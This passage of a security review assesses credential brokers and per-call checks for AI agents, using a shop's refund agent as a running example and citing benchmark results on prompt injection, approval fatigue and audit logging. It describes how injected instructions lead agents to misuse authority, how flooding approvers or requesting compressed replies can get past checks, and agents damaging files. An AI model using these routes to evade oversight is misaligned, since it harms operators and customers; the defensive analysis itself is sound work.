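Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, report much more dramatic results. In a paper dated 31 August, they argue that a secure system must hold even when an attacker controls everything the model produces. They then test a broker of their own against four types of attack:

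- a confused deputy, in which injected text leads an agent to misuse authority it already has;
- the theft and reuse of a credential;
- an injected instruction that leads an agent to use permissions its task doesn't need;
- a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task requires.

They first checked whether four common systems stop these attacks by default. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules for MCP. The first three had no built-in protection against any of the attacks. MCP had partial protection against stolen credentials, because it ties each access token to one server. Mellafe Zuvic had reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph using a different method, which makes this part of the work fairly convincing.

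Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is a Python program of about 160 lines. It issues short-lived access tokens that each work for only one agent. Delegation can remove a token's permissions but never add any. The broker blocked all four types of attack, while a comparison system with one powerful bearer credential blocked none. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design, including attempts to remove restrictions and to use expired tokens, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens.

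In a final experiment, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 with the bearer credential and an average of 1.5 with the broker.

#### Why the gap is so large

The size of this gap follows almost entirely from the simulation's design. The bearer credential let the sub-agent take every action, while the broker permitted only the actions in the delegated task. The broker's figure of 1.5 is therefore the average number of actions in the tasks that the simulation generated. In an environment with ten times as many actions, the same broker would have looked ten times better.

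Dantuluri and Sundi partly acknowledge this. They say the important result is that the sub-agent's reach depends on its task, not on the size of the environment. That is an advantage, but it follows from the rule that delegation can't add authority. The simulation is mainly evidence that their program applies the rule correctly.

It doesn't show how narrow real tasks are. The refund agent has to look up an order, read the returns policy, make a refund and write to the customer, which is already four actions. The comparison system is also unusually weak. Even without a broker, a shop that gave its agent a refund-only key would do much better than one using the 8,100-action agent.

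#### What "blocked" means

Dantuluri and Sundi count an attack as blocked if the agent can't exceed the authority delegated to it. If the refund agent's task includes making refunds, an undeserved refund is within that authority. The broker would allow it, and it would not count as a failure in their experiment. Limiting the agent to an average of 1.5 reachable actions doesn't prevent this misuse if one of those actions is the refund.

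This makes the result for the confused deputy misleading. The paper defines that attack as the misuse of authority an agent legitimately has, which describes the refund problem well. But a broker that checks only whether an action is within the delegated task can't block misuse that stays within the task.

The protection against stolen credentials also assumes that an attacker cannot present the victim's identity, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge. In a separate test, an attacker who could present it was able to use a stolen access token. The system used to identify agents therefore needs as much protection as the credentials.

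Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a security product called LLM Shield that they say follows the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests, and they didn't test the broker with a live model. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that a small program can enforce delegated limits, but very little evidence of how much harm a hijacked agent could do within them.

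### Benchmarks with and without checks

Better evidence comes from benchmarks that run the same attacks with and without a check on each call. AgentDojo gives agents simulated tools for banking, travel, messaging and office work, and puts malicious instructions in the material the agents read. InjecAgent contains 1,054 cases in which a tool returns text that includes an attacker's instruction.

| System | Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
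|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
| AgentCap | InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | −5.9 points |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | −3.1 points |

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao produced the AgentCap figures themselves, running each test once. The Progent figures come from Progent's developers, as reported in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent, agents completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with the 76% its developers report. Developers seem to get better results from their own systems, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

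Still, the reductions are large. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules before the tests and didn't adjust them afterwards. But they already knew the tools and the users' tasks, while a shop can't read its customers' emails before writing its rules. Most of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o weren't covered by the rules, for example because nobody had marked a value as sensitive.

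These benchmarks test checks on calls rather than brokering, but their results without checks suggest how well brokering alone would work. An AgentDojo agent calls a simulated tool by name without presenting a key, much like an agent whose broker attaches the key to every request. Without checks, attackers still succeeded in a third to nearly half of the AgentDojo cases with these two models.

Muruaga's results come closer to the refund problem. Muruaga tested whether the system would block a harmful call if an agent made it, without relying on a model to fall for the attack, so the test is also a reasonable stand-in for a misaligned agent. On InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which require a combination of actions. Of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, because each was a single action that the agent was allowed to take, as an undeserved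 refund would be.

With the same system, attempts in AgentDojo to delete things succeeded 4.0% of the time, down from 38.6%, and attempts to change things, such as scheduled payments, succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. The share of users' tasks that agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky calls and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

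*aiAuthZ* (2026) tests two recent models on 20 banking cases each, with and without a gateway that includes a credential broker. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, so the result is hard to interpret. The gateway did block seven calls that the attacker wanted, so it may provide some protection if a model fails to resist an attack. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

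Evidence is missing on how well brokering itself prevents secrets from being stolen. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) sent agents to fake login pages with invented account details. All seven models entered sensitive details on at least some of those pages. The paper compared defences including safety advice, a list of trusted sites and a tool for checking web addresses, but not a broker. A broker ought to do very well here, since the agent would have only a placeholder to type and the fake site wouldn't be on the list of permitted hosts.

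*CapSeal* (2026) sets out tests of a broker that cover ordinary tasks, prompt injection and the misuse of tools. Kenney and colleagues' scores for Corvic's vault, by contrast, are expert judgements. The most useful experiment would give the same agent the same tasks in three set-ups: with the key, behind a broker, and behind a broker that also checks each call. It should count stolen keys and harmful permitted actions separately, because brokering would probably eliminate most of the thefts but leave the harmful actions almost unchanged.

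## What brokering costs in usability and auditing

A broker that checks every call protects the shop better than one that only attaches the key. But every check takes time, and someone has to write the rules, answer the approval requests and read the logs. These costs also affect security, because a developer who finds the broker too troublesome can paste the key back into a settings file.

### How much delay a broker adds

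Deciding whether to allow a request takes almost no time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) measured a few microseconds per decision. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which tests a broker for coding agents on a single computer, measured 12 microseconds out of 4 milliseconds for the whole request. The broker spent most of the remaining time recording accepted requests on disk so that nobody could send one twice.

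Network calls take much longer. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, timed a broker that changes settings on AWS and on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. A simple proxy that checked each request against a fixed policy added a little over 8 milliseconds. Their full broker typically added 28 milliseconds on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS:

| Step | Kubernetes (ms) | AWS (ms) |
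|---|---|---|
| Check that the request matches its signed approval | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Make sure nobody has used the approval before | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Check whether the target has changed since the approval | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Obtain a short-lived credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Write the result to the log | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total | 28.20 | 136.90 |

A refund broker that attaches a stored key doesn't need to obtain a new credential, and it may not need to check the target's current state. Its delay should therefore be closer to 8 milliseconds than to 137, plus the travel time to the broker if another company hosts it. This is an estimate because He and Yu didn't time such a proxy. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose proxy does attach stored keys, but Ghosh did not benchmark its speed.

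Evaluating the policy sometimes adds appreciable delay. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), which used simulated requests, it took 6.8 of the 12.4 milliseconds that the control system typically added. That is still small compared with an ordinary MCP call, which takes 50 to 500 milliseconds according to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026). That paper measured 0.62 milliseconds for its own checks and logging.

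If an agent makes *n* calls one after another and the broker delays each by *d*, the total delay is *n* × *d*. The refund agent might make four calls for the kettle, so a delay of 137 milliseconds per call would add only about half a second to an email reply. A coding agent that makes 2,000 calls would lose 16 seconds at 8 milliseconds per call, but more than four and a half minutes at 137 milliseconds. It could avoid most of this delay by using one short-lived credential for many calls.

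Operators with very heavy traffic may also reach a limit on how many requests a broker can handle per second. He and Yu's broker handled up to 820 on Kubernetes but only 240 on AWS, because AWS limited how fast it issued credentials.

### Programs and services that don't fit

A broker can help only with requests that pass through it. varlock starts the agent with standard settings that direct programs to its proxy and make them trust its certificate. A program that ignores these settings connects directly to the service and sends the placeholder, which the service rejects. The secret doesn't leak, but the failure is confusing to anyone who doesn't know about the broker.

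Some programs also pin certificates, so they accept only a particular certificate or issuer and reject the broker's. By default, Ghosh's proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic only for hosts that have a secret, so programs that pin certificates can still reach other permitted sites. The operator can have the proxy read all traffic to catch more leaks, but those programs then stop working.

Most of these brokers are built for ordinary web requests. For hosts that receive a secret, varlock doesn't support gRPC, which programs use to call each other, or WebSockets, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions. Ghosh's sandbox doesn't support SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server. A coding agent can normally send its changes over HTTPS, but an agent that maintains servers over SSH needs a different kind of broker or a tool outside the sandbox that holds the login key.

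Searching replies for leaked keys also limits how agents can download data. varlock can't search compressed replies, so an agent can avoid the search by asking for compression. Ghosh's proxy prevents this by requesting uncompressed replies from hosts that receive a secret and refusing partial replies. Downloads from those hosts are therefore larger, and an agent can't resume an interrupted download.

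Services that require signed requests are even harder to support. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* can set a header or replace a placeholder, but neither produces the signature that AWS requires. One possible solution is He and Yu's AWS proxy. The agent's software sends its request to the proxy, which checks details such as the ports a firewall change would open, then forwards the request using a short-lived credential. The proxy presumably signs the request at that point. This approach adds development time for the operator, since someone has to write the checks for each kind of request.

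### Setting up services and finding faults

agentgateway (2026), an open-source gateway project, admits that credential brokering is much easier to describe than to build. Using a finished product also takes work. With Infisical, the shop would store its payment key, write a small configuration that specifies the permitted hosts and how to attach the key, and start the proxy with its own identity and permission to read the key. It would then give the refund agent a separate identity and launch it through a wrapper program. Each additional service that needs a key requires another configuration.

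Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly calls sandboxes "high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring. In DevOps Paradox's *Secrets Management for AI Agents* (2026), GitGuardian's Dwayne McDaniel says developers avoid secrets managers because their employers pay them to deliver quickly, not to reduce risk. That pressure discourages developers from spending an afternoon setting up a broker when they can paste in a secret in five seconds.

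A hurried setup can also leave the broker much weaker than it looks. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira in which a profile lists the tools an agent may use. If the operator forgets to tie an agent's gateway key to a profile, anyone with that key can choose any profile.

Suppose the broker is running and the payment company rejects the kettle refund with the error "401 Unauthorized". A developer with the key in a settings file could look at it and try it by hand. Behind a broker, the developer has to work from records:

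| Possible cause | What the broker's records should show |
|---|---|
| The program bypassed the broker | No request |
| The host isn't on the key's list | A request, but no use of the key |
| The broker put the key in the wrong place | Use of the key, then a rejection |
| The payment company has cancelled the key | Use of the key, then a rejection |

Ghosh's system provides most of this information. It separately records each time it attaches a secret, blocks a misplaced placeholder or refuses a connection, with the reason for any block or refusal. Its proxy also returns readable errors, such as a message that a connection is waiting for someone's approval.

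The last two causes in the table look the same, and the misconfigured connector in Corvic's tests was an example of a misplaced key. The shop could tell them apart by making a harmless test call, such as reading the account's name, right after someone sets up or changes the key. If the test passed then and fails now, the company has probably cancelled the key. Infisical also keeps each credential's version history, so the developer can check whether the failures began when someone changed the credential.

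### Three levels of approval

Some requests are too risky for software to approve alone. Hartman divides requests into three tiers, which might work like this in the shop:

| Tier | Requests it covers | Who approves them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, authorised in advance and normal for the agent | Software, in under 10 milliseconds | A $40 refund to the original card |
| 2 | Moderate risk or unusual for the agent | A person who receives a notification | A $400 refund |
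| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also confirms their identity with a passkey or security key | A new bank account for the shop's income |

If nobody answers a tier 2 request within five minutes, the broker refuses it by default. Hartman sends requests to the team responsible for the agent or the service, then to a manager or a backup, and outside working hours to whoever is on call. This suits a company with several teams, because the people who know the agent's job can best judge what is unusual. In a small shop, every request goes to the same person, so the broker will probably refuse a $400 refund requested at two in the morning.

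For tier 3, Hartman rules out codes from text messages and authenticator apps. A passkey or security key gives much better proof of who approved the request, but it doesn't show that they read it.

Hartman's policy software has to ignore the agent's stated reason, but the human approver sees it and may be easier to persuade. *Names Are Not Objects* addresses this danger by showing the reviewer what the operation will actually affect. For a refund, the shop should take the order, amount and destination from its own records and clearly mark the agent's explanation as unverified.

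Hartman has four measures against approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many:

- a limit on how many approval requests an agent can make in a given period;
- an alert when the pattern of requests changes;
- a compulsory break after a certain number of consecutive approvals;
- occasional test requests that are harmless but look suspicious, to check whether the approver is paying attention.

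Hartman accepts that these measures reduce the problem but do not solve it. The compulsory break also delays legitimate work, and the test requests add to the prompts that cause fatigue.

### How often people approve without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The article also describes a better test, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

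Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than a developer with a real project, because they were working in a test environment. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

People do better when they are looking for threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. Some players who caught every threat did so partly by blocking everything, while 7% of players approved every command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to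 approve actions as they came up allowed 96 of the 238 that went beyond the agent's task (40%).

The large differences between these results are not surprising, because the players knew that threats were common, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A shop employee who approves honest refunds all day is more like the testers.

Approval prompts can fail to prevent harm when users approve actions automatically or when the prompts tell them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents in which agents had damaged or exposed files. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns tool makers not to treat repeated approvals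 as a sign of trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

An attacker can also exploit fatigue by sending many requests. If a person rejects each harmful request with probability *c*, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of *k* requests gets through is:

1 − *c*^*k*

With a 60% rejection rate, an attacker who tries three times succeeds about 78% of the time. Hartman's limit on requests helps, but *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) suggests it isn't enough. Without limits, flooding a simulated approver with requests always worked, and with them it still worked 45% to 60% of the time. A better rule would be to suspend the agent after the first rejection of a clearly harmful request, so the attacker can't try again.

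The most useful change is probably to ask users fewer and better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that combine related actions into one decision, or interrupt the user only when an action would leave the sandbox. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they read questions about what the agent intends to do, although they may reject many plans as unhelpful rather than dangerous.

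Fixed limits should settle most of the refund agent's cases, and an automatic reviewer could examine unusual ones before a person sees them. A person might then receive three requests a day, few enough to read properly.

### What the broker's log records

When a shop stores its key in eight places, the payment company's log may show that the key was used but not which program used it. A broker can record every use in one place. It can also record the attempts it refuses, which never reach the payment company and may be the earliest sign that someone has hijacked the agent. The Tuskira gateway that Pogorelec describes logs each call it denies.

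Hartman specifies twelve fields for each log entry. After the broker issues an access token for the kettle refund, they might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of event | Credential issued |
| Time | 14:02:31 UTC on 4 March |
| Agent's identity | The refund agent, with its user and session |
| Hash of the request | A fingerprint of the request that the agent signed |
| Decision | Approved |
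| Approval tier | Automatic |
| Permission scope | Make refunds |
| Lifetime | 60 seconds |
| Target service | The payment company |
| Action | Create a refund |
| Approver | "auto" |
| Correlation ID | A code that links this entry to related ones |

The log entry shows which agent received access, when and on whose approval, without including the access token itself. But it doesn't contain the order number or the amount. At best, those are in the agent's signed request, and the log stores only a hash of it, so the shop has to keep the requests as well. It can then use the hash to prove that nobody has changed a request since it was logged.

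Hartman's preference for short-lived access tokens creates a more serious gap. The agent uses them to call the payment company directly, so those calls don't pass through the broker. "Usage" is one of the draft's event types, but the broker can't record it without information from the target service or software on the network. An agent that made one refund and an agent that made 600 in the same minute could leave identical entries. Every call does pass through a proxy, which is another reason to prefer one for refunds.

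### Gaps in the record

#### One identity for many agents

If several agents use the shop's key, the payment company sees the same caller each time. Brennenstuhl (2026), in *What I Learned Building an Identity Broker With Coding Agents*, describes the same problem when several people share an agent that has its own "robot account". The agent acts with all its users' permissions combined, and nobody can tell who made which request.

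Brennenstuhl and Magnus Jungsbluth's remedy is delegated identity. Each user grants the agent chosen permissions on a service such as GitHub, with an optional expiry date. When the agent calls a tool, a gateway exchanges the agent's access token for one tied to that user's grant. The agent never receives this second token. The broker bases every decision on both the user and the agent. The service can then apply the user's permissions, though its log may still not show that an agent made the call.

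Delegated identity works only with services that support it. If the payment company offers only account-wide keys, the shop can at least request a separate key for each agent.

#### A call without a reason

The broker's log can show that the agent refunded order 58213, but not whether it did so because a kettle was broken or because it followed an injected instruction. To find out, an investigator needs the email, the order record and the other text the model had read. The agent's own explanation is useful but may be false, particularly if someone had hijacked the agent.

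The shop should therefore store this material where the agent can't change it, under the same correlation ID. Ghosh also labels each observation as trusted if it comes from the system itself, or untrusted if it depends on what the sandbox sent. These labels help investigators avoid taking an agent's claim as fact.

Storage should also reveal tampering. One common method is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before:

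*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and *H* is a hash function. If someone changes the kettle refund from $40 to $400, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later one. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes or delete the most recent entries. The shop needs to keep a copy of the latest hash on another system to detect this.

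Hartman's draft keeps the log out of the other components' reach and describes hash chaining as part of the design. But its feature list includes hash chaining only in the most advanced version, so a small organization may not get it. A hash chain can prove that an entry hasn't changed, but not that it was true when the broker wrote it.

#### Logs that become sensitive

Full records of requests help investigators, but they also help thieves. The demonstration set-up for Tuskira's gateway stores the text of requests to models and their replies, up to one mebibyte each, and that text could include customers' names and complaints. An operator who deploys the set-up unchanged may unintentionally collect a lot of personal data.

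The main remedy is to remove sensitive values before writing the log entry. Kenney and colleagues recommend deleting login headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses, but keeping the connector's name, the policy decision and the correlation ID. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) goes further and logs the names of a request's attributes without their values, along with the rule that applied and a hash of the policy in force. An investigator can then see which rules applied at the time, but can't fully reproduce the decision without the original request.

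Hashing the sensitive values without a key would leave a refund amount even easier to guess than a card number. Ghosh uses keyed hashes for the contents of observations.

Deleting a customer's data from a hash chain is also awkward, because it would look like tampering. *aiAuthZ* includes crypto-erasure, which generally means encrypting the data and later destroying the key. This leaves the chain intact but makes the data unreadable.

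#### Records that don't match

Stand-ins make it harder to match records across systems. The agent's history might contain [NAME_1] and `placeholder-refunds-01`, while the broker's log names a connector and the payment company's log has a refund number and perhaps the last few characters of the real key. After the shop changes the key, the same placeholder stands for the new key. An investigator needs the tables that link stand-ins to real values and a record of which version of the key the broker used.

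If the payment company accepts a reference with each refund, the broker can include the correlation ID. Otherwise, the investigator has to match entries by time and amount, which won't distinguish two $40 refunds issued in the same minute.

Hartman recommends regularly comparing the broker's records with the target service's own log. Let *B* be the set of refunds in the broker's log and *P* the set in the payment company's. The shop should examine:

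- *P* \ *B*, the refunds that the payment company made but the broker didn't record;
- *B* \ *P*, the refunds that the broker recorded but the payment company didn't make.

Suppose the broker recorded 212 refunds and the payment company recorded those and three more. Someone may have stolen the key, an employee may have made the three refunds by hand, or a compromised broker may have made them without logging them. Comparing the two records can expose the last of these, which checks inside the broker can't be relied on to catch. A refund that appears only in the broker's log may have failed.

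### When the log fails

Hartman's broker must not issue a credential if it can't write to the log. This rule protects the shop against an attacker who disables the log before asking for refunds. It also lets an operator treat a missing entry as a sign that no credential was issued, rather than that the log was down.

The same rule means that a full disk on the log server can stop every refund. Hartman's broker also stops issuing credentials if the decision component, the delivery component or the vault fails. If *a*₁ to *a*₄ are the fractions of the time that these three components and the log each work, and they fail independently, the broker works for this fraction of the time:

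*A* = *a*₁ × *a*₂ × *a*₃ × *a*₄

If a broker depends on four components that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, it works about 99.6% of the time. That is about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with about nine hours for a single component.

Other failures are less disruptive. If the approval service is down, low-risk requests still go through, but the broker refuses the rest. If the identity service is down, existing sessions continue, but new ones can't start.

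Hartman provides an emergency procedure in which two people together can bypass the decision component for 30 minutes, and a review is compulsory afterward. But the procedure still has to write to the log, so it doesn't help when the log has failed.

The rule also doesn't guarantee a complete record, because an agent that already has an access token can keep using it after the log fails. This hardly matters if the token lasts 60 seconds, but the AWS credentials in He and Yu's tests last at least 15 minutes. A proxy, by contrast, can refuse the agent's next request once the log fails.

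The broker may also crash between sending a refund and recording the result, and retrying could pay the customer twice. He and Yu attach a unique identifier to each request so that the restarted broker can check with the target service whether the action went through. In their test of 50 crashes, the 25 that came before the call changed nothing at the target. After the other 25, the broker recorded every outcome correctly without repeating an action. If a service has no way to look up an earlier request, the broker requires a new approval.

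An attacker could use the rule against the shop by flooding the log until it fails. Ghosh's system reduces this risk by recording at most 20 of the proxy's own refusals a second and counting the rest in a summary. It stops the sandbox if it can't save an important record, such as the use of a secret, but lets work continue if it loses only the confirmation that an approved action has finished. In both cases, it tries to note what is missing.

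The shop should refuse a refund if it can't first record the order, the amount and the agent, but it can keep working if a routine status message is missing. This seems better than treating every log entry as equally important. The shop should also be able to write the important entries to a second machine, so that one full disk doesn't stop everything.

Reliability matters because people work around systems that often fail. Hartman lists undocumented bypasses, created under pressure to restore service, among the threats to the design. After the third interruption in a month, somebody may put the payment key back into the refund agent's settings "just until the log is fixed", which leaves the key unprotected and its use unlogged.
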